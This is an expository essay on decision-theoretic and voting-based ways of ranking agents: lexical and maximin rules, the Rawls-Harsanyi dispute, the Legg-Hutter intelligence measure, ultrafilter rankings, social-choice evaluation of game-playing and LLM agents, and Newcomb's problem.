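Lexical rules violate the continuity axiom. With the threshold at 2, a certain 21 is better than a certain 5, and a certain 5 is better than a certain 0. Continuity requires some mixture of 21 and 0 to be exactly as good as a certain 5. But any mixture with a chance of 0 is less likely to reach 2 than a certain 5 is, so it is worse. A mixture with no chance of 0 is a certain 21, which is better.

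Maximin also violates independence, but the threshold rule satisfies it. Under maximin, C beats D on the first three environments, where their worst results are 6 and 1, but the two tie once the fourth is included because both score 0 there.

Without continuity, there may be no numerical score. Gérard Debreu proved this in 1954 for the lexicographic order on the plane, and Dean's *Utility Maximization 2* gives a short version of the proof. Suppose two real numbers describe each agent, say its safety and its usefulness, that safety comes first, and that some function *u* gives every such pair a single score that respects this order.

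For any level of safety *a*, the agent (a, 2) must score higher than the agent (a, 1), so there is an interval between their scores. If *b* is a higher level of safety than *a*, even (b, 1) must score higher than (a, 2), so the intervals for different levels never overlap. Each interval contains a rational number, so every real number *a* would have its own rational number. There are more real numbers than rational numbers, so no such function exists.

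The proof needs a continuum of safety levels, but an evaluator with a finite list of agents can always give them numbers in the right order. For the rule with the threshold at 2, for example, the evaluator could give each agent 100 points for every environment in which it scores at least 2, then add its mean. A gets 405, C gets 304.5 and B gets 106. This works as long as there are four equally likely environments and no two means differ by 100 or more. No single formula works for every combination of safety and usefulness.

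The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that we can represent a person's preferences by a list of utility functions if the preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, even if they violate continuity. Each lottery gets a list of expected utilities, and we compare the lists like words in a dictionary. In Chipman's example, the first utility function gives 0 to ruin and 1 to everything else, and the second is wealth. With *n* possible outcomes, the list needs at most *n* − 1 functions.

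The argument is geometric. If we treat lotteries as points in space, every preference gives a direction of improvement. We can find a flat surface with all these directions on it or to one side of it, and this surface gives the first utility function. Directions that lie on the surface are ties for that function, so we repeat this within the surface to find the second function. Each step leaves fewer dimensions, so the process must end.

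The list is less precise than a single utility function. In Chipman's example, the second function can assign ruin a value of −1 or −1,000 without changing any preference, because it is used only when two investments have the same chance of ruin, which makes the term for ruin the same for both.

We can also put the hierarchy in the probabilities. *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) keeps one utility function but uses a list of probability distributions. For example, suppose a die has a one-in-six chance of landing on each face, an infinitely smaller chance of landing on an edge, and an infinitely smaller chance again of landing on a corner. One bet pays $1 if the die lands on face 2 or any edge, and another pays $v if it lands on face 1. The bet on face 1 is better if *v* is even slightly above 1. If *v* is exactly 1, the bets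 tie on the faces, and the other bet is better because it also pays on edges.

Lexicographic probabilities solve a problem for ordinary expected utility, which ignores events with probability zero. Suppose two agents do equally well in every environment the evaluator expects, but one of them fails in an environment the evaluator gives probability zero. Expected utility ranks them equally, while lexicographic probabilities rank the agent that doesn't fail higher. The unexpected environment can only break ties, however, whereas under maximin an agent's worst result decides its rank no matter how unlikely that result is.

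### A risk of one in a million

Suppose one agent is certain to be safe, and its work is worth 1. A second agent is safe with probability 0.999999, and its work is worth a million. A rule that puts the probability of safety first ranks the certainly safe agent higher. It would still do so if the second agent's work were worth a trillion and its chance of being unsafe were one in a trillion.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, uses a similar case against maximin. Someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but the Chicago job requires a flight and the plane might crash. Maximin forbids the flight, however small the risk and however good the job. Harsanyi says that following maximin amounts to giving the worst possibility a probability of one, or nearly one. He accepts that maximin sometimes leads to sensible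 choices, but only when those choices also have the highest expected utility, or close to it.

Another problem is that the second criterion matters only if two agents tie on the first, and measured probabilities rarely tie. Suppose we run two agents a million times each, and both have a true failure rate of one in a million. Their failure counts will differ about 69 percent of the time. The rule will then rank them by luck, and the value of their work will have no effect on the ranking.

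One reply is to count any agent as safe if its probability of safety meets a threshold, for example 0.99999, and then compare averages. The productive agent now ranks higher. But an agent just above the threshold still outranks one just below it, even if the second is worth far more. Whether an agent meets the threshold also depends on whether we count one use or many. An agent with a one-in-100,000 chance of failing per use meets it for a single use, but over 100,000 uses it has about a 63 percent chance of failing at least once.

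This kind of threshold also violates independence, because adding an environment in which both agents do equally badly can reverse their order. Suppose X is safe with probability 0.99999 and worth 1, while Y is safe with probability 0.9999 and worth 100. X meets the threshold and Y doesn't, so X ranks higher. Now add an environment, with probability one half, in which both agents are certain to fail in the same way. Neither meets the threshold now, so we compare averages and Y ranks higher.

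Some philosophers propose treating very small probabilities as zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to Nicolaus and Daniel Bernoulli and discusses it mainly as a way to deal with gambles of infinite value. This rule would also make the productive agent count as certainly safe. However, a thousand separate one-in-a-million risks add up to about one in a thousand, and an evaluator who ignored each of them would miss the total.

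We could instead treat small differences in safety as ties. This can produce a cycle. Suppose differences of less than 0.005 don't count.

| Agent | Probability of safety | Average |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.990 | 30 |
| Q | 0.994 | 20 |
| R | 0.998 | 10 |

P and Q tie on safety, so P ranks higher on its average. Q ranks above R for the same reason. But R is safer than P by 0.008, which is too large a gap to count as a tie, so R ranks above P. Fixed bands, such as 0.990 to 0.995, avoid this cycle, but they bring back sharp cutoffs between nearly equal scores.

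The remaining reply is to accept the ranking, on the ground that some goods should not be traded for others. The philosopher John Rawls, for example, gave basic liberties absolute priority over economic gains. Harsanyi objects that a philosopher should not tell poor countries that no amount of development could justify even a small curtailment of civil liberties. When the rule is used to rank agents, an agent that does nothing may rank first, because almost anything useful carries some risk. The evaluator can also no longer measure safety and usefulness on one scale. If no chance of a million could make up for a small risk of failure, then the evaluator can use "a million" only to compare the agents' work with other work, not with safety.

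Researchers have built lexical rules into reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) present algorithms that maximise one reward, then maximise a second without giving up any of the first, and so on. They prove that the algorithms converge to policies that are optimal in this sense, and use the algorithms to impose safety constraints. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies a version in which a reward stops having priority once it reaches a set level. This leaves more room to increase the later rewards, but requires someone to choose the level.

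### Rawls and Harsanyi

The best-known dispute over maximin is about how to judge societies. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asks which principles people would choose if they didn't know their social position, interests or talents. He argues they would adopt the *difference principle*, which judges institutions by how well the worst-off people do under them. If two societies are equally good for the worst-off, Rawls's lexical version compares the second-worst-off, and so on.

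Harsanyi used the same thought experiment before Rawls, but assumed that people would give themselves an equal chance of being anyone and maximise expected utility. They would then choose the society with the highest average utility. If the four environments in our table were four people, Rawls's principle would favour A, which gives everyone 5, while Harsanyi's would favour B, which gives three people 1 and one person 21.

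Harsanyi argues that the difference principle has unacceptable consequences. Suppose two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under the difference principle, the drug goes to the patient with cancer, who is worse off, although it would do the other far more good. The principle also seems to forbid saving for future generations, who will probably be richer, and Harsanyi points out that Rawls had to add a special assumption to avoid this.

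Rawls thought that sacrificing the worst-off for a greater total would treat them merely as a means. Harsanyi replied that refusing someone a scarce drug does not use that person for anything, and that if it did, giving the drug to the patient who gains less would use the other patient in the same way.

Rawls replied in 1974 that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for a society's institutions, not for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi thought this a very poor defence, because a government dividing medical resources among several hundred thousand people faces the same choice as the doctor, and Rawls gave no reason why the number of people should matter.

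Rawls makes a stronger reply in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), where he says that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty are "two very different things", and that his reasons for the first do not depend on the second. If so, the Chicago job example doesn't count against maximin as a standard of fairness, because it concerns one person's risks, but the patients example remains a problem because it concerns fairness between people. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the disagreement was not really about decision theory. On his account, Rawls excluded probabilities to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's equal chances express an ideal of impersonality.

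If the environments in our table represent risks to one agent, Harsanyi's objection to letting a remote possibility decide everything applies in full. If they represent different people, the case of the two patients shows how much everyone else can lose when the worst-off come first.

Harsanyi did see a practical use for maximin as an approximation, for example in studies of income tax, because it requires few detailed comparisons between different people's utilities.

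## Voting rules: letting each environment rank the agents

Maximin needs less information than an average, but the evaluator still has to compare results from different environments to know which result is worst. *Pairwise majority* compares results only within each environment. It ranks agent A above agent B if A does better than B in more environments than B does better than A, whatever the margins.

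In our table, C scores 6 in each of the first three environments, A scores 5 and B scores 1. The fourth environment reverses this order. C therefore beats both A and B by three environments to one, and A beats B by the same margin, so the ranking is C, A, B. Expected utility gives the opposite ranking, B, A, C, because B has the highest average score and C has the lowest.

This rule is useful when the environments have no common unit. If scores are in seconds in one environment and dollars in another, averaging them requires an exchange rate, but taking a majority vote does not. The drawback is that B's lead of 16 over A in the fourth environment counts no more than A's lead of 4 in the first. As with leximin, the ranking can also change if the evaluator divides an environment into several. If the fourth were split into four, B would beat A by four votes to three. Weighting each vote by the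 probability of its environment solves this problem, but then the evaluator needs the probabilities.

### Cycles

Majorities don't always produce a ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described the problem in 1785, and three agents are enough to show it.

| Agent | Env. 1 | Env. 2 | Env. 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| G | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| H | 3 | 1 | 2 |

G beats F in environments 1 and 2, H beats G in environments 1 and 3, and F beats H in environments 2 and 3, so each agent loses to one of the others.

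Comparing two agents by counting wins is like averaging their leads with every lead counted as 1, whatever its size. But an agent's leads depend on its opponent, so it has no single score that we could use to compare it with every other agent.

F, G and H each score 1, 2 and 3 once, so if the environments are equally likely, every rule that depends only on how likely an agent is to reach each level ranks them equally. If we add 0.1 to each of F's results, F stochastically dominates G, but G still beats F in two of the three environments. This is a strong objection to majority rule if a 3 in one environment is as good as a 3 in another. If the environments have no common unit, the objection doesn't apply, because we can't say that F reaches the same levels as G.

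### The Legg-Hutter measure

An average never produces cycles, because it gives each agent a number. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed an average over an enormous range of environments as a definition of intelligence. They started from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, give the formula, which in our notation is

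Υ(g) = Σ 2^(−K(E)) · V(g, E).

The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is at most one. V(g, E) is agent *g*'s expected total reward in environment E. K(E) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on some fixed computer, called the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs 13 bits counts for one eighth as much as one that needs 10.

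This measure is an expected utility. If no complete program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most one. Dividing each weight by the total turns the weights into probabilities and multiplies every agent's score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. An evaluator who treated reward as utility and thought simpler environments more probable would therefore rank agents exactly as the measure does.

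The weights depend on the reference machine. Suppose the four environments in our table need programs of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits on one machine, and 2, 3, 3 and 1 bits on another. (Real programs would be much longer, but adding the same number of bits to each changes no ranking. Nor does dividing all the results by 21 to keep them below one.)

| Program lengths | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
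| 1, 2, 3, 3 | 5 | 3.5 | 5.25 | C, A, B |
| 2, 3, 3, 1 | 5 | 11 | 3 | B, A, C |

Legg and Veness accept that no reference machine is the natural one. A machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour agents good with lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour agents good with logical rules. They expect the choice to matter for ordinary learning programs, though perhaps not enough to make a test useless.

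They estimate a closely related score by sampling, because K can't be computed in general. They generate random bits until they have a complete program, run the agent in the environment that the program defines, and average the rewards over many programs. A program of *n* bits comes up with probability 2^(−n), so short programs get more weight. Their reference machine is BF, a language with eight symbols, and they added an instruction for randomness. They discard programs that run too long. They run each program twice, once with the signs of its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random should score about zero.

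### Arrow's theorem

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects to the score's dependence on the reference machine and its preference for simple environments. He says that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex. He proposes treating the environments as voters instead. His agents and environments are deterministic, so each agent gets a definite total reward in each environment.

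To compare two agents, Alexander imagines an election with three possible verdicts as candidates: the first agent is more intelligent, the second is more intelligent, or they are equally intelligent. Each environment ranks first the verdict that matches the rewards it gives the two agents. We then need a method for combining the votes into one result.

The economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem concerns methods that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more candidates into a group ranking. We might want such a method to meet two conditions. *Unanimity* means that if every voter prefers one candidate to another, so does the group. *Independence* means that the group's ranking of two candidates depends only on how the voters rank those two. Arrow proved that with finitely many voters, the only methods that meet both conditions are dictatorships, in which the group always follows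 one particular voter.

Pairwise majority meets both conditions but can produce cycles, so it doesn't always give a ranking. The *Borda count* always gives a ranking but violates independence. It gives an agent one point for each rival it beats in each environment, so C gets 6 points, A gets 4 and B gets 2. Suppose we add three poor agents that score 0 in the first three environments and 1, 2 and 3 in the fourth. They fall between A and C in the fourth environment, so A gains more points than C. A now comes first with 16 points, ahead of C with 15 and B with 14, even though C still beats A in three of the four environments.

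A dictatorship would rank agents by their performance in a single environment. Alexander shows why that fails as a test of intelligence. For any agent, we can build a second agent that repeats the first one's recorded actions in that environment, regardless of what it observes. The second agent gets the same reward and therefore the same rank.

### Ultrafilters

In 1972 the economists Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed that dictatorship is avoidable with infinitely many voters. Their solution uses an *ultrafilter*, which is a list of the sets of voters that can decide an election. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, explain it with four conditions on these winning sets:

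- The empty set does not win.
- Adding voters to a winning set gives another winning set.
- For any set of voters, either that set wins or everyone else does.
- If two sets win, the voters who belong to both also form a winning set.

Alexander and Pedersen include the last condition to prevent cycles, though it would be absurd in an ordinary election, where two majorities may have only one voter in common. Suppose the environments in which agent 1 beats agent 2 form a winning set, and so do those in which agent 2 beats agent 3. By the last condition, the environments in both sets also form a winning set. In each of these, agent 1 beats agent 2 and agent 2 beats agent 3, so agent 1 beats agent 3. Agent 1 may beat agent 3 in other environments too, but a winning set still wins when environments are added to it, so agent 1 ranks above agent 3.

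With finitely many environments, one of them must be a dictator. Applying the last condition repeatedly shows that the overlap of all the winning sets also wins, so it contains some environment. Either that environment wins alone or all the others win together. The others can't win, because every winning set contains that environment. So it wins alone and decides every comparison.

This argument fails with infinitely many environments. If we number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, then the set of all environments from 10 onwards, the set from 11 onwards, and so on all overlap in pairs, but no environment belongs to every set. An ultrafilter is called *free* if no single environment is a winning set by itself, and mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist. Alexander ranks one agent above another if the environments in which it earns more form a winning set in a fixed free ultrafilter.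 This rule compares every pair of agents and never produces a cycle, and adding another agent doesn't change how the existing ones rank.

### What an ultrafilter ignores

The rule's major drawback is that it ignores margins, so a lead of 10,000 in some environment helps an agent no more than a lead of 0.00001. Alexander replies that every environment has otherwise identical counterparts whose rewards are 10,000 times and 0.00001 times as large. This is a good reply if the rewards are arbitrary points, but it doesn't help an evaluator who has already measured the results in utility and knows that one lead matters more than another.

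With a free ultrafilter, we can also leave out any finite number of environments without changing the ranking. No single environment forms a winning set, so for each one, all the others together do. The overlap of finitely many winning sets also wins, so the environments that remain after we leave out finitely many still form a winning set. An evaluator can test agents in only finitely many environments, so testing alone can't settle which of two agents ranks higher.

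Proofs show that free ultrafilters exist, but logicians have also shown, in a precise sense, that nobody can write one down. Suppose one agent does better in every even-numbered environment and another in every odd-numbered one. One of them must rank higher, but the four conditions don't determine which. Alexander sees this as an advantage, since different ultrafilters could stand for different kinds of intelligence. He also suggests that it partly vindicates scholars who think intelligence can't be defined.

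Alexander's results about teams show that the rule can produce strange rankings. Suppose a new agent looks at its first observation, then imitates one specialist if the observation is an even number and another if it is odd. If each specialist is the better of the two in its own half of the environments, the new agent does as well as the better specialist in every environment. Yet Alexander proves that it must tie with one of them, because only one half of the environments can be a winning set, and in that half the new agent only matches the specialist it imitates.

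He also proves that if we replace both members of such a team with higher-ranked agents, the new team ranks higher. Ranking by average score doesn't guarantee this. Suppose two agents each average 12, scoring 20 in one half of the environments and 4 in the other. If a team uses each agent in the half where it scores 4, the team averages 4. A team of two agents that score 5 everywhere averages 5, even though its members have lower averages than the first team's members. I don't think this counts against averages, because the first team does worse by using its members badly.

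### An agent that stops once it has earned enough

Alexander's most useful example here is an agent that quits. Any agent can be copied to make a quitter, which behaves the same way until its total reward reaches some target, then does nothing. If doing nothing always earns zero and rewards are never negative, the original earns at least as much as the quitter in every environment, so the quitter can never rank higher.

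If rewards can be negative, the original may reach the target and then lose everything. Alexander concludes that the ranking should depend on how risk-averse the evaluator is. Someone who mainly wants a safe total of 1 will prefer the quitter, while someone who wants the highest totals may prefer the original. He suggests that the choice of ultrafilter could settle this, along with many other hidden choices.

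I doubt that it can do so fully. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely environments. In 99 of them, continuing past the target earns one more point, and in the other it loses 1,000. The original wins the vote 99 to 1, although continuing loses about 9 points on average. Now suppose continuing loses one point in 51 environments and gains 1,000 in the other 49. The quitter wins 51 to 49. Majority rule is neither cautious nor bold here, because the result depends only on which agent scores higher in each environment, not by how much. An ultrafilter can favour environments that punish agents, but it can't make a large punishment in one of them count more than a small one.

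For an evaluator who uses expected utility, some of the dislike of large losses belongs in the conversion from gold to utility, since Alexander's rewards can stand for amounts of gold from a mine. This is simpler than changing the rule, and only the dislike that remains, if any, calls for a rule such as Buchak's.

### Voting on a finite list of tasks

Real contests have a finite list of tasks, so Arrow's theorem applies and every voting rule must violate at least one of its conditions. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) proposes a framework called Voting-as-Evaluation, which treats each task or game as a voter and lets the evaluator choose the voting rule and the weight of each task.

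The choice of rule matters even in our small table.

| Rule | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality: a point for each first place | 0 | 1 | 3 | C, B, A |
| Approval: a point for each place in the top two | 4 | 1 | 3 | A, C, B |
| Borda: a point for each rival an agent beats in each environment | 4 | 2 | 6 | C, A, B |
| Copeland: a point for each rival an agent beats by a majority | 1 | 0 | 2 | C, A, B |

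A is never first and never last, so plurality puts it at the bottom and approval puts it at the top.

Lanctot and colleagues compare voting rules by three main properties. *Condorcet consistency* means that an agent that beats every other by a majority comes first. *Population consistency* means that if two batches of tasks agree on a winner, that agent also wins when we combine the batches. *Clone consistency* means that adding near-copies of an agent doesn't change which of the other agents wins.

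Risk-weighted expected utility violated population consistency when an agent won one batch of environments, tied on the other and lost overall. Rules with Condorcet consistency can violate it too. Suppose the first batch contains two copies of each environment in the table for F, G and H. The three agents form a balanced cycle, so a rule that treats them alike makes all three joint winners. The second batch has three environments. Two rank the agents F, G, H, and the third ranks them G, F, H. F beats both rivals in this batch, so F wins it. But over all nine environments, G beats both F and H by five to four. A rule with Condorcet consistency must therefore choose G overall, although F was a winner in both batches and G was a winner in only one.

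No deterministic voting rule can have both population consistency and Condorcet consistency. Of these two, plurality, approval and Borda have only population consistency, and Copeland has only Condorcet consistency. Lanctot and colleagues favour *maximal lotteries*, a rule that has all three properties because it chooses by lottery.

The rule is based on a game in which two players each name an agent. The first player wins the margin by which their agent beats the other's, or loses it if their agent does worse. The rule gives each agent the probability with which a player should name it to avoid losing on average. In the balanced cycle, F, G and H each get one third. In the second batch, F gets probability 1. The two batches therefore produce different lotteries, so there is no shared result for the rule to preserve when we combine them. To turn the lotteries into a ranking, Lanctot and colleagues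 place every agent with a positive probability at the top level, remove those agents, and repeat with the rest.

### A human among the programs

Lanctot and colleagues tested their framework on published results for eight game-playing programs across 54 Atari video games. The games award points on very different scales. In the skiing game, every program scores below −10,000, far outside the range of the other games, so an average of raw points would give skiing a weight unrelated to its importance. Ranking the programs within each game avoids this problem.

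All nine voting rules tested ranked a program called Rainbow first. A human player and a program that acts at random were then added to the comparison.

| Rule | Human's place out of 10 | Rainbow's place |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1 | 2 |
| Approval (top three) | 3 | 1 |
| Borda | 6 | 1 |
| Copeland | 7 | 1 |

The human had the best score in 19 of the 54 games, and Rainbow in 11. But in head-to-head comparisons, six of the eight trained programs beat the human in more games than they lost. Plurality gives no credit for coming second, so it favours a player who is very good at some games and poor at others. Most of the programs were also variants of DQN, and probably took first places from each other.

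Which ranking is better depends on its purpose. Someone who can pick a different player for each game will want one that is often the best, and plurality is a reasonable guide to that. Someone who has to use the same player for every game should care more about how it usually does, which Copeland and Borda come closer to measuring. None of these rules measures how much better the human was in those 19 games.

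The disagreements can be larger when there are more agents. Lanctot and colleagues also used 46 tasks to rank 150 programs that learn new tasks by repeated attempts. After thirteen attempts at each task, approval (counting top-ten finishes), Borda and Copeland each put a different program first, and Copeland's winner came seventh under Borda.

### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) describes a contest in which the ranking depended on both the rule and the environments. The contest tested whether agents built on language models could cooperate with strangers. Twenty-five teams submitted agents that all used the same small model, Gemma 2, so they competed on the code around it.

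The agents acted in five kinds of text-based simulation. Friends had to agree on a pub, merchants haggled over prices, workers decided whether to strike, villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show played short games of cooperation and betrayal. In some runs, copies of the submitted agent made up most of the group, while in others the agent was in the minority among characters the organisers had written. The final tests used versions of these simulations that the teams had not seen.

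Raw scores were not comparable between situations, so the organisers mainly used Elo, the rating system from chess. Smith and colleagues then recalculated the rankings using repeated maximal lotteries, Copeland, and ranked pairs, which accepts the largest majorities first and skips any that would create a cycle. They also tried a method that treats every run as a separate ballot instead of first combining the runs of each task. Five of the agents placed as follows among all 26, including a baseline.

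| Agent | Elo | Maximal lotteries | Copeland | Ranked pairs | Separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (tied) | 2 (tied) |
| fluffy_fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 (tied) | 4 (tied) |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2 (tied) | 8 | 13 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 (tied) |

in2ai_megamind ranks about the same under most of the rules, but taehun_cgcal's rank varies widely. These five agents had similar Elo ratings. The 24-point gap between in2ai_megamind and taehun_cgcal gives the higher-rated agent an expected win rate of only about 53 percent, so small changes in method could easily reorder them.

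The five agents with the highest Elo ratings then played with each other and the baseline. This time Elo, maximal lotteries, Copeland and ranked pairs all put taehun_cgcal first, fluffy_fluffyagent second and hgyun_loss_aversion third. Under Elo, in2ai_megamind fell from first in the earlier round to last of the six.

Changing the agents that in2ai_megamind was grouped with therefore affected its rank more than changing the rule had. The rules agreed in the final, so taehun_cgcal's lead in that group didn't depend on any one way of counting. That lead doesn't show that taehun_cgcal cooperates better in general, since it had placed anywhere from second to thirteenth with other partners.

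### Choosing a voting rule

Evaluators can choose a voting rule by the properties they want. An evaluator who expects to combine batches of tasks from different laboratories has good reason to insist on population consistency, while one who thinks no agent should rank above an agent that beats all its rivals will insist on Condorcet consistency. These properties still leave several rules to choose from, and an evaluator who wants both must accept a lottery over agents.

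Another approach is to test how well each rule predicts new results. Lanctot and colleagues did this with 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances. They ranked the 52,958 players using about 28,000 of the games. In the other 3,000, they counted the pairs of players who finished in the opposite order to their ranking. They repeated this with 50 random splits of the games.

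Copeland made the fewest errors, and approval also did significantly better than Elo. Plurality was about as good as Elo, and Borda was significantly worse. Players averaged only about four games each, and some played far more than others. Borda adds up points, so it rewards playing often, which may partly explain its poor result. It might do much better in a contest where every agent attempts every task.

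A voting rule can also predict well which agent will finish ahead without predicting how much any agent will gain. In our table, A beats B in three of the four environments, so a rule that ranks A first will usually predict the winner correctly, but an evaluator who wants the largest total should still choose B.

Stability is an even less reliable guide to choosing a rule. If we split the tasks in half many times and chose the rule whose two rankings matched most often, we could end up with one that lists the agents alphabetically, since its rankings would always match.

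## Newcomb's problem: scoring a decision theory by how its followers fare

In the comparisons so far, every agent met the same environments with the same probabilities. In Newcomb's problem, the environment an agent is likely to meet depends on how it tends to choose. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of it in 1969.

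A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box or both boxes. Before you choose, a predictor examines you. If it predicts that you will take only the opaque box, it puts the million in that box; otherwise it leaves the box empty. Nobody can change the contents afterwards. Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take two.

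| | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) | Average | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxers | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxers have a much higher average, but maximin ranks two-boxers first because their worst result is better. Under mild risk aversion, one-boxers rank first. With Buchak's rule and r(p) = p², for example, they score 980,100 and two-boxers score 1,100. One-boxers have the higher average whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

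However, the ranking changes if we treat "the opaque box is full" and "the opaque box is empty" as two separate environments. When the box is full, two-boxers get $1,001,000 and one-boxers get $1,000,000. When it is empty, two-boxers get $1,000 and one-boxers get nothing. Two-boxers do better in both environments, so any sensible rule that gave both kinds of agent the same chance of a full box would rank two-boxers first.

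### Evidential and causal decision theory

These two ways of dividing the problem correspond to two theories of choice. *Evidential decision theory* treats your choice as evidence about your circumstances, while *causal decision theory* counts only what your choice would cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, both calculate an expected utility from probabilities that depend on the option, but the causal theory requires this dependence to be causal.

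Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), gives formulas that make the difference easy to see. Let K stand for the possible circumstances, which here are just a full box and an empty one. For an option *a*,

evidential value: V(a) = Σ p(K given a) · u(a, K)

causal value: U(a) = Σ p(K) · u(a, K).

If we measure utility in dollars, the evidential values are the averages in the table, 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both. For the causal values, let *m* be your probability that the million is there. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000*m* and taking both is worth 1,000,000*m* + 1,000, so taking both is better whatever *m* is.

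Philosophers still disagree about which answer is right. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) defends taking both boxes if the predictor works from statistical patterns, as a real one could. He thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate people's thoughts. If the simulation were conscious, you couldn't tell whether you were the person or the simulation. The simulation's choice would cause the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so Neal thinks the causal theory also favours taking one box in this case.

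### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich if they're so smart. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), the philosopher David Lewis answered that two-boxers never had the chance to take a million. The box was already empty when they chose, because the predictor put the money there only for people it expected to choose irrationally, which for Lewis meant taking one box.

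Lewis would have liked to show that a predictor could reward irrationality whatever the true standard of rationality. He concluded that this couldn't happen under the evidential standard, at least not if the agents knew the predictor's policy. Suppose a predictor announces that it will leave a million for whichever choice the evidential theory counts as irrational. If that choice is taking one box, then taking one box is near-conclusive evidence of a million, which makes it rational by the evidential standard. The same argument applies to taking both boxes, so the policy is impossible. Lewis therefore called the dispute a standoff, because causal theorists can consistently deny that one-boxers' winnings show their choice was rational, while evidential theorists can consistently accept it.

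Wells defends the causal side with a case called Bluecomb, which uses the same boxes but makes the million depend on whether an observer judges that you have blue eyes. Suppose blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take two. One-boxers will be much richer, but only because they have blue eyes, and each of them leaves $1,000 behind for no reason. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is similar. If the predictor works from a brain scan, one-boxers are rich because they have the kind of brain it rewards.

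The comparison is good for judging a choice made after the scan, but weaker for judging a way of choosing. A green-eyed person gains nothing in Bluecomb by learning to take one box, but in Newcomb's problem someone who becomes a committed one-boxer before the predictor scans them can expect a million.

### Greene's experiments on decision theories

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Preston Greene (2018) wants to judge decision theories by how well their followers do. But he thinks the money evidential theorists make in Newcomb's problem doesn't vindicate their theory, because their success doesn't generalise.

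His main example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Once you have seen what is in them, your choice gives no further evidence about their contents, so evidential theorists take both boxes, as causal theorists do. The predictor expects this, so they usually find $1,000 in one box and nothing in the other. People who would take one box whatever they saw usually find the million. Many one-boxers may be reasoning from how such people fare. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reports that few of the one-boxers in one of his undergraduate classes were evidential theorists, since many agreed that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both were transparent.

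Greene compares a decision theorist to a researcher testing a medicine, who varies one thing and measures its effect on another. In Newcomb's problem, we could vary the act while holding the contents of the boxes fixed. Taking both boxes then always yields $1,000 more than taking one. Or we could vary people's decision theory, starting before the prediction. The theory then affects what the predictor puts in the box, and followers of a one-boxing theory end up richer. Greene thinks the two sides disagree about which of these experiments matters, not about how to define expected utility. Someone who cares only about causes can still favour one-boxing, because adopting a one-boxing theory causes people to get the $1 million.

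He prefers to test theories because he finds it odd for rationality to be a handicap. He thinks that among people with the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, those who tend to do best are the most rational. He also follows the economist Thomas Schelling, who judged rules by their results. In one of Schelling's games, two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either side, and players who choose at random win half the time. But most people say heads, so they win more often.

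There is a difficulty with running such experiments, even in imagination. Philosophers usually describe a decision problem by what the agent believes, and beliefs alone don't determine how much anyone gets. The predictor might be much worse than people think. Greene's solution, which he calls an *idealised experimental resolution*, has three steps:

1. Describe the agent's beliefs in as much detail as the decision requires.
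2. Imagine a situation in which those beliefs match the real chances.
3. Work out the average result of each act, or each decision theory, over repeated trials.

People already do this when they say that one-boxers are richer, since they assume that the predictor is as reliable as the agent believes.

Greene also requires that agents can calculate without limit and that rewards depend on an agent's theory only through what the agent chooses or would choose. He calls the second requirement *theory-extensionality*. We can drop the first if we want to know which theory works best for people with limited time and ability. We then fix the problems, the abilities and the time allowed, and compare the theories' weighted average success.

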